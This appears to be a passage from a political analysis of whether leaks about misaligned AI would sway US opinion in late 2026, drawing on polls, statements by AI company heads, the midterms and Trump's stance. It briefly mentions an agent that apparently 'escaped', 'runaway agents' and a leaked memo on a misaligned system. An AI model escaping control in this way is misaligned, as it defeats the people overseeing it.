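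The officials responsible for the programmes exposed in 2010 and 2013 defended them, whereas some heads of AI companies have given warnings about their own industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier had to be paced. People are more willing to believe a warning when the person giving it stands to lose money by it. But a Quinnipiac poll that month found that only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Some people will suspect these leaders of exaggerating how powerful their products are, or of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Late in September several of the companies also signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves, which a president under pressure could cite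 as a reason not to act.

Jain's title, with its claim that voters "don't care", sums up the argument that pressure would fade. AI ranks very low among voters' concerns, and officials rarely fear voters who put an issue below ten others. The best reply is that salience measured in quiet months is a poor guide to what follows a shock, as the oil spill showed. This is a good reply about the first weeks after a leak, but not about the months after, because concern about the spill also faded quickly.

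Competing news would make the disclosures fade from public attention faster. In September 2026 Gallup's respondents put inflation, immigration and a war in the Middle East ahead of technology. In October 2010 a midterm campaign had crowded the Iraq war logs out of the news, and the 2026 midterms could have done the same to the disclosures. But Pew noted that AI had itself become an election issue, with candidates in both parties debating data centres, regulation and jobs. A campaign can therefore also draw attention to an issue, though data centres seem to have received more of it than runaway agents.

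Doubt about the technical facts could also weaken a leak's effect. Few people can judge whether an agent "escaped" or whether engineers set up a test badly, and a company can truthfully describe an alarming event in dull terms. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, stressed this gap when the university released the poll. A leaked memo about a misaligned system would therefore address the less common concern.

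On the other hand, outside investigators can settle some of the doubt, as METR did in August when it quantified the Hugging Face attack. Knowledge may work in the same direction. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Marketplace, by contrast, reported that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Quinnipiac's respondents rated their own knowledge, though, and Rutgers found a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know.

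Trump is the most prominent opponent of restraint on AI. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and argues that slowing down would give China an advantage. Republicans who trust him have a reason to treat a leak as an attack on the country's lead in AI, and Republican opinion of WikiLeaks reversed in 2016 when he praised it. So far his position has not persuaded most of the public. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, and most Republicans and most Democrats said AI was developing too fast.

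His opposition matters more in Congress than in the polls. Democrats won both houses in November, so a bill on AI safety could reach him, and he could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house and therefore many Republican votes, so the opinion of Republican voters matters most for such a law. In Navigator's poll, 61% of them wanted more regulation, but their concern about AI has fallen 10 points since 2023.
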